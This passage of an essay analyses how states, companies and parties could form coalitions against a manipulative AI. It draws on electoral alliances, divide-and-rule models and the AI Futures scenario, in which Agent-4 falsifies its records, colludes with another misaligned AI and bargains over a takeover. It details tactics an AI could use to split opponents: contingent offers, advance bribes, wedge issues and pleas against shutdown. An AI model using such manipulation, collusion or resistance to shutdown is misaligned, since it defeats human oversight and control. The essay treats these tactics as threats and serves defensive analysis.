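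Colonial history partly supports this view, since European powers that hated each other still took land from the same peoples. But those powers also often fought each other, and some peoples did better than others partly because of the allies they chose. The argument is strongest for AIs that are far more capable than people, can communicate freely with each other, and remember what they agreed. It is much weaker for systems that do short tasks under supervision and keep no memory of them.

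The AI Futures scenario has examples of both outcomes. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and joins forces with a misaligned Chinese system, later called Deep-2, because neither can take over alone. A third system, Elara-3, is mostly aligned and sides with the United States. When officials have Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. Human experts find the results ambiguous because Agent-4 has altered its own records and cast suspicion on Elara-3, but the president shuts Agent-4 down anyway.

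Later the two misaligned AIs estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over the world and make a deal with Elara-3 instead. Deep-2 will get half of the universe beyond Earth, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter to look after on behalf of the United States and its allies. The story is just one imagined scenario, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape it, finds it a little too fast and too optimistic.

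Judging by the story's numbers, a small guaranteed share could in principle be enough to get an AI to defect. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have divided a successful takeover in the same proportions as the deal, with a third going to Agent-4, then Agent-4's expected share from attempting a takeover would be a third of 10%, or about 3.3%. An AI that cared only about its expected share should prefer a guaranteed 5% from humans.

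But Agent-4 would have to believe the guarantee. Once it had betrayed Deep-2 and given up its weapons, people would have little reason to honor the guarantee, and they would find it just as hard to confirm that Agent-4 had given up everything. In the scenario, the three AIs deal with this problem by designing another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce their agreement. They can trust Consensus-1 because they built it, whereas most governments do not know about the agreement to divide the universe.

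Ulemek's unit deserted Milošević and kept its guns. An AI that changed sides might likewise keep its computing power, access to other systems and original goals. A coalition would be safer asking such an AI for evidence people could check themselves, such as the location of hidden copies, than giving it new powers to fight its former ally.

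## Who could lead groups that distrust one another?

The AIs in the AI Futures scenario built Consensus-1 to enforce their bargain, but opposition parties have nothing like it. Once their joint candidate takes office, he controls the police, the budget and most appointments, and his partners have only his word that he will share power. A party that can win alone, like the one Șar and Ayan Musil describe in Hungary, avoids this problem. Parties that can't win alone may still prefer to run their own candidates and risk losing.

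In Kenya in 1992, President Daniel arap Moi won with 37% of the vote against seven opponents. South Korea's military regime held on in the late 1980s with 36%, because neither of the two main opposition candidates, who had 54% between them, would step down. *Committed or Conditional Democrats?* (Gandhi and Ong, 2019) gives both examples and adds that opposition parties find it especially hard to make believable promises, since they have short time horizons and little reputation to lose. Rival parties can accept a compromise leader, even if they dislike each other, when each fears that leader's victory less than another term for the ruler.

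### Koštunica, Kibaki and Mahathir

Serbia's opposition alliance had 18 parties in 2000, and its best organiser, Zoran Đinđić, was unpopular with voters. The alliance instead ran Vojislav Koštunica for president of Yugoslavia, the federation to which Serbia belonged. He led a small party, had never worked with Milošević and had condemned NATO's 1999 bombing of the country, so the regime had trouble presenting him as a foreign agent. Koštunica won, and Đinđić became prime minister of Serbia. Splitting the offices gave both men something to win but did not settle who would decide the hardest questions. Koštunica had opposed sending Milošević to the war crimes tribunal in The Hague, but Đinđić's government sent him there in June 2001, and Koštunica's party left that government in August.

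Mwai Kibaki had finished second to Moi in 1997. When Moi picked Uhuru Kenyatta as his successor in 2002, Raila Odinga and several other ministers left the ruling party and backed Kibaki. Kibaki and Kenyatta were both Kikuyu, which made it harder to turn the election into a contest between ethnic groups. Kibaki was also 71, so younger rivals could hope to succeed him soon. According to Odinga's side, a private memorandum promised them half the cabinet and a new post of prime minister for Odinga. After winning, Kibaki gave them fewer ministries than they expected and did not create the post.

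Mahathir Mohamad was the most surprising choice of the three. As Malaysia's prime minister from 1981 to 2003, he had dismissed his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, who then went to prison, and his government had detained opposition leaders without trial. The opposition coalition, Pakatan Harapan, nominated him in January 2018 because he could reassure Malay voters who distrusted some of its other members. It promised to seek a royal pardon for Anwar, who would then become prime minister. The coalition won in May, and the king pardoned Anwar within days, but Mahathir never set a date for the handover. He resigned in February 2020 as his party, BERSATU, was leaving the coalition. Another BERSATU leader then formed a government with parties the coalition had beaten in 2018, and Anwar did not become prime minister until November 2022.

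All three alliances had broken apart within three years. In 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Dr Elvin Ong* (2023), Ong argues that opposition parties campaign together when they think the regime is vulnerable and believe they need each other to beat it. Both reasons disappear once they win. In *Uniting Against Autocrats*, Wahman (2012) points out that fair elections improve a party's chances while it is in opposition, but once in office it can use the old unfair rules to stay there.

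Kenya's second power-sharing deal was firmer. The 2007 election, in which Odinga ran against Kibaki, ended in ethnic violence that killed more than 1,000 people. Kofi Annan, the former head of the United Nations, mediated the deal, parliament wrote it into the constitution, and Odinga became prime minister in 2008. The arrangement lasted until the next election. Odinga could insist on a legal guarantee because Kibaki still needed his cooperation to govern, whereas in 2002 he had given his support first and then had to wait for what he had been promised.

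### Would supporters accept a rival's leader?

Even if party leaders strike a deal, their voters may reject it. Gandhi and Ong imagine a ruling party, I, and two allied opposition parties, A and D, placed on a line in that order according to their policies. If D would lead the new government, a supporter of A votes for the coalition only if

v + p > |A − D| − |A − I|.

Here *v* is how much the voter values changing the government, and *p* is the value of the ministries A would get as junior partner. The right-hand side is how much further the voter's preferred policies are from D's than from the ruler's.

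In an invented example, I stands at 0, A at 2 and D at 8. If D leads, A's supporter needs *v* + *p* to exceed 4. If A leads, D's supporter needs it to exceed only −2, because the ruler is even further from D than A is. The leader therefore doesn't have to stand in the middle, and may only need to reassure the supporters who might otherwise side with the ruler.

Gandhi and Ong tested this in Malaysia before the opposition coalition had said who would lead it. BERSATU, which Mahathir had founded after leaving the ruling party, had a pro-Malay programme and policies close to that party's. The DAP, a secular party with mostly Chinese and Indian supporters, opposed special privileges for Malays. Interviewers telephoned Malaysians between 14 August and 25 September 2017. The researchers excluded the ruling coalition's supporters and respondents from two eastern states with very different politics,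 which left 2,195 people. Of these, 1,277 supported a party in the opposition coalition and 918 supported PAS, an Islamist opposition party outside it.

The interviewers asked everyone how likely they were to vote for the coalition, and more than 90% of its member parties' supporters intended to. Later they gave each person one of three messages at random and asked again. The control group of 716 heard only that the coalition might win enough seats to form the government. Another 736 also heard that the DAP would have the most seats in the coalition, so its leader would be prime minister. The remaining 743 heard the same about BERSATU.

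Support for the coalition was 32 percentage points lower among BERSATU supporters who heard that the prime minister would come from DAP than among those in the control group. In a regression, this drop was 30 points larger than the drop among supporters of the other member parties, and the difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. DAP supporters' support did not change significantly when they heard that BERSATU would lead. PAS supporters reacted to the DAP message about as strongly as BERSATU supporters did, which suggests that policy was the main reason.

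Gandhi and Ong think DAP supporters stayed because they had no acceptable alternative. That is plausible, but the experiment varied only the messages, and the two parties' supporters differed in many other ways. Only 5.75% of the people contacted took part, and telling an interviewer that you might desert a coalition has no consequences for the respondent.

The coalition's later decision fits the results well. BERSATU won 13 of the coalition's 113 seats in 2018 and the DAP won 42, yet the DAP accepted BERSATU's leader. BERSATU's supporters could have gone back to the ruling party or over to PAS, and two years after the election BERSATU joined forces with both. A coalition may have to give a group with a good alternative the leader it prefers, but that alternative also makes it easier for the group to leave later. Among states facing a manipulative AI, the one most able to live with the AI's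 terms would have similar influence over who leads.

### Leading when there is no office to win

An opposition candidate gives voters one person to unite behind and takes power if elected. In a coalition against an AI, different people could fill these two roles. Someone has to propose a plan and bring the parties together, but that person doesn't need to control any computers afterwards. Rivals should find such a leader easier to accept than a presidential candidate, though a leader without power can promise them very little.

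| Possible leader | Who might trust it | What it could commit to |
|---|---|---|
| A convening state | Its allies, and rivals that do not see it as a contender | Its own laws and data centres, and a meeting with a draft agreement |
| An international body | States that have a say in running it | Inspections and reports that its members have authorised |
| A scientific panel | People who accept its account of the facts | Published findings, but no action |
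| Heads of AI companies | Some of their staff, investors and governments | Their own training and releases, within limits set by boards and the law |

A state with a large AI industry could make the most valuable commitment by restricting its own companies, but its rivals would suspect it of trying to keep a lead. A state without one would be in a position more like that of Koštunica, who had a small party and threatened few of his partners. Britain, which falls between the two, got both the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023. The declaration committed them to little, and a neutral host might get no further if the strongest states did not want an agreement.

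An international body could outlast any one government, though it would depend on its members for money and access. A scientific panel like the one the UN General Assembly created for AI in 2025 could judge whether an incident met an agreed threshold, but governments would still have to act on its findings. The most workable arrangement would probably have scientists judge the evidence, an international body carry out inspections and a neutral state call the meetings. Groups that distrust one another would fear each of these less than one leader who did everything, but any of the three could delay the others.

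### What the company heads managed in 2026

Company heads can act faster than any of these bodies because they decide what their own laboratories do. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress in what AI systems can do, without halting training, so that safety work could catch up. The call tested how far one company head could lead the others. The blogger Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support.

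Their support did not commit them to the same thing. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic had. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model from the public would do little to contain a misaligned system inside the company that built it.

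Mark Zuckerberg openly rejected the idea that AI companies had to move together. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports his argument that customers will avoid AI agents that disobey them and that companies are liable for the harm they cause. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking rivals to do the same. Zuckerberg supported independent evaluators and said other laboratories could follow Meta in putting most of their computing power into products instead of AI that improves itself, so he was closer to Amodei on some safety measures than the headlines implied. His argument works best for faults that customers notice, but a manipulative AI might please its users while turning them against each other.

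In Alberto's account, President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The charge had some basis, since Amodei wrote that pacing could work without sacrificing the United States' lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown. These conditions may have made the plan more acceptable in Washington, but China could hardly treat the man who set them as a compromise leader. Amodei also runs one of the leading companies, and a slowdown that treated all companies alike would tend to preserve their ranking. Musk endorsed the proposal anyway, so a company's position in the race doesn't explain everyone's response.

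The two leading companies had done somewhat more by December. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei set out principles for a law and wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued.

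It is hard to know how much this slowed anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. It accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race for superintelligence while trying to lead them towards better safety practices.

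Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed similar standards, and said its pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI wanted an agreement among laboratories but named no verifier or penalty, whereas Amodei wanted a law letting regulators or licensed outsiders block a model. The two companies closest to cooperating therefore still disagreed about who should have authority over them. Amodei had persuaded his main rival to copy one measure, but he could not bind Meta, the White House or China.

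### Who controls AI after the victory?

Coalition partners who lost out in Kenya and Malaysia got another chance because elections continued and neither Kibaki nor Mahathir could govern without other people. Odinga became prime minister after five years and Anwar after four and a half. A group that came out of a struggle against an AI with the best remaining AI systems might soon stop needing anyone else's cooperation. Its partners might then have no later election in which to punish a broken promise. This is the main reason to expect that rivals facing an AI will fear each other's victory more than coalition partners usually do.

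An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a state considers domination by its rival as bad as domination by the AI. It should join the coalition if

p₁(1 − q₁) > p₀(1 − q₀).

*p* is the chance of defeating the AI, and *q* is the chance that the rival dominates after a victory. The subscript is 1 if the state joins and 0 if it stays out. Suppose joining raises the chance of victory from 40% to 70%, but requires the state to open its AI programme to inspectors. If the state thinks the rival would have a 20% chance of dominating after a victory if it stayed out, it should join only if it thinks that chance would be below 54% if it joined. If joining raises the chance of victory only to 50%, the limit drops to 36%.

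The answer changes a lot if the state sees domination by its rival as only half as bad as domination by the AI. With the first set of numbers, the state should join unless it is more than 97% sure that the rival will dominate. So rivals don't need to trust each other much if they are convinced that the AI is worse.

How the coalition wins also matters. If its members shut down data centres everywhere, nobody gains a powerful new system, although the countries with the most chips and engineers could rebuild first. If one member defeats the hostile AI with its own AI, that member may become far stronger. Rivals will probably find a shutdown easier to support, even if using another AI seems more likely to work.

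The members could share control of any powerful system they kept. Five governments might each hold part of a digital key, with any three parts needed to run the system. Three governments could run it against the wishes of the other two, and it would also take three to block it. If the system needed four parts, misuse would require four governments, but any two could stop it from running. That may be acceptable for a research system, but it would be dangerous if the coalition relied on the system for defence, because the hostile AI would need to win over only two governments to stop it.

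Split keys would fix the main fault in Kenya's memorandum, since members would hold their shares before victory instead of waiting for the winner to hand them over. But a member with a secret copy of the system could run it without the others. The order in which members give things up can also wreck an agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear facilities under an international authority, but keeping its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused.

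Mutual limits would require less trust, because each side would keep its own AI systems and accept the same cap on them. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, when each worried that the other might become safe from retaliation. Each could use satellites to check the other's large radars and launch sites. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice.

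AI training is harder to see from space, and a cheater could gain more quickly. A limit is safe only if the others can discover a violation and respond before the cheater gets a decisive lead. If that lead takes six months of secret work, and inspectors need two months to notice and governments another three to respond, the response would come just in time. If AI research tools made the secret work three times as fast, the cheater would have its lead at about the time inspectors noticed. The limit would have to be low enough to leave a wide margin of time.

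The cap also needs a measure that rivals accept. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, according to Diario TI. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Limits on chips would be cruder but easier for a rival to check.

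Some company leaders would rather rely on competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman say competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and Zuckerberg also speaks of a balance of power. Several roughly equal developers could stop any one from dominating. But each would fear falling behind, and a manipulative AI could exploit that fear. Mutual limits seem the better first step, because they preserve a balance while reducing the reward for racing. Shared control would make more sense for a single system that the coalition could not do without.

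### One leader gives a manipulator one target

A leader whom everybody accepts is hard to replace, so an adversary can badly damage a coalition by removing or capturing that person. Venezuela's authorities barred María Corina Machado, who had won the opposition's primary, from the 2024 presidential election. The coalition's first substitute could not register either. It then chose Edmundo González, who kept Machado's voters because she campaigned for him. The coalition survived because it could replace its candidate and keep the same plan.

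A manipulative AI might leave a leader in place and exploit them. If it could read the leader's messages or advise them every day, it could learn which arguments persuaded the leader and which members the leader found hardest to deal with. It could also send members false instructions in the leader's name. A coalition could guard against this by naming deputies in advance, requiring a second person to confirm important instructions face to face, and barring the leader from making concessions alone. These rules would slow the coalition down, which could hurt it if the AI did something nobody had planned for.

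## Can a coalition foresee and resist offers meant to split it?

An adversary that cannot capture a coalition's leader can still approach its members one by one. A wedge is an offer, threat or issue used to separate members of a coalition. In Mexico, the PAN gained a block of seats in 1988 and soon stopped protesting against the ruling party's fraud, which shows how effective a wedge can be. Members who understand why such offers succeed have a better chance of preparing for them.

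### How rulers and states divide their opponents

Weingast's ruler has to pay one group in every round, but *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), by Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, explains how a ruler can rob every group without paying any of them. In the model, groups have to cooperate to remove him. If one group proposes this, he taxes it punitively and gives the proceeds to the groups whose agreement it needs, who then prefer to keep him. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody makes the proposal. He must be able to afford the bribe if someone does, so in the model, foreign aid and income from natural resources help such rulers. Cason and Mui give Mobutu, the former ruler of the Congo, as an example. An AI could have an equivalent of oil revenue if it could supply software, research or protection from hackers using few of its own resources.

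*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) treats dividing and conquering as a family of related methods, including sabotaged communication, bribes and penalties. It considers an outsider who will be harmed if other people cooperate, and models those people as players in one of two games. In a stag hunt, the situation Weingast's groups face when the ruler robs both of them, the outsider may only have to make the players doubt one another, which a blocked message could do. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating today, and only the prospect of future rounds keeps them cooperating. The outsider could increase the reward for cheating or lead the players to expect fewer future rounds.

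States use similar methods against hostile alliances. Crawford argues in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011) that the wedges, or attempts to split an alliance, likely to have significant effects rely on selective accommodation, meaning concessions to one potential enemy that leave a state free to deal with another. Britain tried this with Italy in the late 1930s and failed, while Germany succeeded with the Soviet Union in 1939. A wedge can succeed without the target changing sides, as long as the target leaves the fighting to others. According to CNA (2022), an American research organisation, Crawford advises a state planning a wedge to ask whether it can outbid its adversary on what the target wants most, whether it can deliver the reward without anyone else's help, and how soon it can do so. A capable AI might do well on all three.

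Wedges often fail, however. CNA's analysts studied six Chinese and Russian attempts to detach American allies between 2013 and 2021 and found only one clear success, Russia's use of arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. China's pressure on Australia pushed it closer to the United States. The analysts concluded that rewards generally work better than coercion, as Crawford had argued. Izumikawa had already disputed Crawford's claim, arguing that many historical cases contradict it and that states turn to coercion when they perceive a grave threat. Six cases are too few to settle the dispute, and they may understate how often rewards work, because an ally that quietly accepted one might not look like the target of a wedge.

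A divided population can be a problem for its ruler too. The politics blog Duck of Minerva describes a model by the political scientist Brenton Kenkel in which a conqueror who collects tribute may not benefit from divisions among his subjects, because people who are fighting each other have less time to produce anything worth taking. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would likewise have reason to keep them too divided to resist it but not so divided that they went to war.

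### An offer that costs almost nothing

Suppose resistance to an AI needs three groups, A, B and C. If all three resist, each gains 10. If any of them drops out, those still resisting lose 2. The AI offers C nothing and makes A and B a contingent offer, meaning one whose value to one party depends on whether another accepts. Each will get 11 if it accepts and the other refuses, but only 1 if both accept. The table shows what A gets if C resists.

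| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 10 | −2 |
| A accepts | 11 | 1 |

A does better by accepting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both accept, so each gets 1 instead of 10, and the AI pays 2 in total and never has to pay the 11. Talking doesn't solve the problem, because A would want to accept even if it were certain that B would refuse.

Without the condition, the AI would have to pay A 11 outright. B and C would then give up without being paid, since they could no longer win. *Divide-and-conquer contracts* (2025) analyses offers with this structure, in which the first party does best by accepting, whatever the others do, the second does best by accepting once the first has, and so on. The contingent offer gets the same result for 2 instead of 11 because the AI owes the large payment only if somebody refuses.

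But the offer works only if A and B believe it. Let *p* be the chance that the AI keeps its promise, and suppose that a group it cheats gets nothing. If B refuses, accepting is worth 11*p* to A, which is less than 10 when *p* is below 10/11, or about 91%. Joint refusal is then stable again. Joint acceptance is stable as well, however, because a group that refuses alone still loses 2. A should refuse only if it thinks the chance that B will refuse is above

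(2 + p)/(12 − 10p).

| Chance that the AI keeps its promise | How likely B's refusal must be for A to refuse |
|---|---|
| 100% | Refusing is never best |
| 90% | 97% |
| 75% | 61% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 25% | 24% |

A coalition can therefore make refusal much less risky by lowering its members' confidence in the AI's promise from 90% to 75%, without convincing them that the AI always lies. The exact figures depend on invented payoffs and on the assumption that C will certainly resist, but a group left out of the bargaining might not.

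### Would the AI keep its promise?

A coalition member offered a separate deal has good reason to doubt that the other side will keep it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of war to AI systems with roughly human-level power. A war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is always a settlement that both would prefer. They may fight anyway if one side is growing stronger, because that side will be able to demand more later and cannot credibly promise not to.

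For example, suppose humanity and an AI are dividing 100 units of resources this year and another 100 next year. A war now would destroy a fifth of the total and give the winner the remaining 160. Humanity has a 75% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.75 × 160 = 120 to humanity. Peace is worth at most 108, even if the AI hands over all 100 units this year, because next year it needs to offer humanity only what a war would then be worth, which is 0.10 × 80 = 8. The AI could promise more, but humanity couldn't hold it to that. They fight, although peace would have left all 200 units to share.

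Goldstein expects such shifts because developers can make AI more capable with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may help to improve their successors. He is writing about bargains with humanity as a whole, but a separate deal looks even less secure. The AI has a reason to give A what it promised only while A could help to stop it. Once A has accepted and the coalition has collapsed, A can't easily recreate that threat. Goldstein discusses bargains like this, in which the settlement itself changes the balance of power, and gives control of high ground as an example.

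Some AIs might still pay. An AI that expected to need other partners would want a good reputation, and one that expected to become very rich might find the payment trivial. Goldstein mentions that a rising power may have less reason to renegotiate when both sides benefit from trade. And if A thinks B will probably accept, even a small chance of being paid is better for A than resisting in vain.

Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities. This would make a general peace easier to keep, but it would also make the AI's promises to individual groups more believable. I still expect the cap to help the coalition overall, because its members would have more time to act and more future chances to reward each other's loyalty.

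### What if the AI pays in advance?

The best objection to relying on Goldstein's argument is that A's doubts stop mattering if the AI delivers what it offers first. It might give A money, a working drug or details of a rival's military plans.

Up-front payments cost the AI more than conditional promises do. A payment made today can't depend on what B does tomorrow, so the AI has to give A the full 11. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2021) finds a similar difference in a model of a leader who approaches committee members one at a time. If she promises to pay only when her policy passes, votes cost her almost nothing. Votes bought with up-front payments can cost much more, but she still benefits from being able to offer them because they let her pass policies that promises could not.

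Their reasoning can be applied to a vote on whether an AI may keep running. Suppose the AI needs the votes of two governments out of three. If the vote passes, the AI gains 5 and each government loses 3. Promises fail because the AI would have to compensate two governments in full, for a total of 6, which is more than it gains. But if it pays the first government 3 in advance, it can't get that money back, so it now only has to compare the 5 it stands to gain with the price of one more vote. If the second government refused, the AI would pay the third. The second knows this and sells its vote for almost nothing, since refusing would only delay the result. The AI has spent about 3 to gain 5, while the governments have lost 9 between them and received about 3.

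The second government objected just as strongly as the first, so its low price didn't mean it cared less. Chen and Zápal warn in general against taking a cheap vote as a sign that the voter cares less.

If the AI pays in advance, it has to trust A instead. Chen and Zápal assume that members who accept an offer are committed to voting as agreed. If A could take the 11 and resist anyway, the AI would have wasted its money. So it would want A to do something A couldn't undo, such as handing over the coalition's plans or removing inspectors from a data centre. A coalition should watch for steps like these even when it can't see the payments behind them. It could also make bribery riskier for the AI by promising to readmit any member that disclosed a deal and changed its mind.

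### The conquistadors' allies

Three conquests show how an outsider can benefit from local rivalries. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men. Two years later he took the Aztec capital with an army in which perhaps one soldier in fifty was Spanish. Many of the others came from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that the Aztecs had fought for decades. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with fewer than 200 men, just as a civil war over the throne was ending. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and he seized ports around the Indian Ocean with some local help.

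Kokotajlo (2020) uses these cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to challenge the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He cautions that he is not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

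Critics point out that European diseases killed vast numbers of people in the Americas. But disease didn't give Afonso his victories, so it can't explain all three cases. Technology and experience of conquest probably mattered too. The Spaniards were also divided. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger force to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited most of its men. So rivalry among the local peoples doesn't by itself explain why the Spaniards were the ones who exploited it.

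A more interesting criticism is that the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés as much as he was using them. They saw the Aztecs as the oppressive rulers and the Spaniards as useful coalition partners. They helped defeat the Aztecs, but they couldn't control what the Spaniards did afterwards. On this reading, the closest modern parallel would be a state that used a misaligned AI to defeat a rival. That state would not think it was deserting a human coalition, because it would never have joined one.

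People have discussed the possibility of an AI takeover for decades, while the Tlaxcalans could have known little about what the Spaniards had already done in the Caribbean. But an AI could address every group in its own language on the same day, whereas Cortés had to make his offers through interpreters.

### Which rivalries could an AI use?

An AI would find plenty of existing disagreements among the people who might oppose it.

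| Who disagrees | A possible wedge | What they could settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Rival states | Military help for one of them | Limits that apply equally to all |
| AI companies | Faster research for the company that keeps the AI running | A pause that starts on the same day for everyone |
| People concerned with present harms and those concerned with future ones | Support for one side's laws if it drops the other's | Measures that help with both, such as outside evaluation |
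| People who disagree about AI welfare | A plea not to be switched off | A way to pause a system without deleting it |

An offer meant to divide states could look like a concession. In *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy*, Crawford and Vu (2021) argue that states can use arms-limitation deals to divide their adversaries, because such deals affect whom each state trusts and fears. An AI might offer to accept limits under one government's supervision. Other governments would then wonder what that government was getting in return.

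Companies may be easier to tempt than states because their leaders can act quickly. The dispute over present and future harms already causes infighting, as Park and Tegmark observe, so an AI would only have to keep the infighting going.

The dispute over AI welfare is unusual because it could split a coalition without the AI having to bribe anyone. Some people think that AI systems may have interests that matter morally, and others think this is absurd. Members of the first group might oppose a shutdown on principle if they came to see it as killing. Goldstein suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions as a way to prevent war, which some coalition members would surely consider a surrender. A plea from the AI could be sincere, so the coalition could not dismiss it just because it was convenient for the AI. Members would therefore do better to agree in advance on how to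 pause a system and store it safely, though someone could later steal or restart the stored copy.

### Publishing offers

CNA recommends monitoring and exposing attempts to subvert allied governments. Exposure can hurt whoever made the offer. In January 1917 Germany secretly proposed an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war, and promised to help Mexico recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers intercepted the message, and its publication in March turned American opinion further against Germany. But Mexico did not reveal the offer, and a coalition can't count on a tempted member to report one.

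Publication would not by itself defeat the contingent offer either, because accepting is A's best choice even when everyone knows what the AI has promised to whom. But publication can reveal contradictions, such as the AI promising the same computing power to two governments, which would give members less reason to believe either promise. Members also need to know about separate deals before they can punish them. An AI might respond by inventing offers to make A suspect B of hiding one, so members would need a trusted way to check whether an offer was real.

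Openness can conflict with safety. Cason and Mui's players resisted more often when the ruler could not tell who had opposed him. A coalition might therefore publish the AI's offers but hold its own votes in secret.

### Pledges against separate deals

Members could also promise in advance not to bargain alone. Cason and Mui cite some American airline unions that united in a group called Airline Workers United after airlines had used the bankruptcy courts to get concessions from particular unions.

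*Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement* (2008) examines a similar problem in lawsuits with fixed costs. Suppose, as an invented example, that two people could each win 10 from the same defendant, and a trial costs 12 whether one or both sue. Together they would gain 8 after costs, but either would lose 2 by suing alone. The defendant can settle with one for slightly more than 4 and pay the other nothing. The paper finds that plaintiffs can do better jointly through payments to each other, voting rules, and binding promises to refuse discriminatory offers.

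A covenant to reject unequal offers might not cover the contingent offer, because that offer treats A and B identically. A and B would have to promise to reject any offer that leaves out a member or depends on what another member does.

They would also need a way to enforce the promise. Suppose a member that makes a separate deal must pay a penalty of 4. If B refuses, A now gets 7 by accepting and 10 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets −3 by accepting and −2 by refusing, so A does better by refusing in both cases. The AI could cancel the penalty by raising each offer by 4, but it would then have to pay 10 in total instead of 2. Deposits held by a neutral bank would make the penalty more believable than a bare promise to pay would.

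Requiring members to split the AI's payments equally among all three could be even more effective. If B refuses the offer, A gets 10 by refusing too, but keeps only 3.7 of its 11 by accepting. If B accepts, A gets 1.7 by refusing, since its third of B's 11 more than covers its loss of 2, but only 0.7 by accepting. The AI's original offer therefore fails without any penalty. To tempt a single member away from a united coalition, the AI would have to pay more than 30. This only works with benefits that members can share and can't hide, which may include money in a bank but would not include secret information about a rival.

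Governments have broken such pledges under heavy pressure. Britain, France and Russia agreed in September 1914 not to make peace separately, but Russia made a separate peace in March 1918, after the Bolsheviks had taken power. France made a similar promise to Britain in March 1940 but signed an armistice with Germany that June, when German troops were in Paris. A pledge might stop a member from taking a tempting offer, but it is much less likely to bind one that is losing or has a new government.

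A coalition also needs to choose its voting rules carefully. According to CNA's report of his remarks, Crawford warned that NATO's need for unanimity lets an adversary gain a great deal by winning over one member, even a weak one. A coalition facing an AI could require unanimity before any member accepted a deal with the AI, but let a large majority decide on action against it. That majority would still need to include every group whose participation was essential, such as A, B and C in the example.

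CNA also advises the United States to deepen its alliances early, so that members would lose more by leaving. Settling disputes early can do the same for a coalition by making victory worth more to its members. If success were worth 14 each to A and B, a promise of 11 would no longer tempt either of them away from joint resistance. The AI could promise 15 instead without giving up anything more if both accepted, though they might find the larger promise harder to believe. Settling disputes early is probably more useful against wedge issues. For example, members who had already agreed on how to store a paused AI would not have to debate its welfare for the first time in a crisis.

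### Does warning people help?

The best evidence on advance warnings comes from research on misinformation. In a method called inoculation, psychologists warn people about a manipulative technique and show them a weak example of it. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek et al., 2022) tested five short videos about techniques that included scapegoating and false dichotomies, both of which an AI could use to set groups against each other. In six randomised studies with 6,464 participants, the videos made people better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy content from untrustworthy content. A field study with about 22,600 YouTube users also found that recognition improved, but only by about 5% on average.

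The effect can fade. Maertens and colleagues (2021) had people play a game about producing fake news and then rate the reliability of headlines. The benefit lasted at least three months when the researchers tested the players regularly. In an experiment without regular tests, it was no longer statistically significant after two months. A warning given years before an AI tried to split a coalition might therefore do little unless people had practised in the meantime.

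Warnings can also make people too suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of games like this one and found that players had become more inclined to call all news false, but no better at distinguishing true news from false. In a coalition, such suspicion could help the AI, because A has to believe B's honest promise to resist. An AI might spread warnings about manipulation to make members stop trusting one another.

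Telling people that a message came from an AI is not enough either. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written policy arguments with different labels. Most participants believed the labels, but those told that an AI had written the argument found it about as persuasive as the others did.

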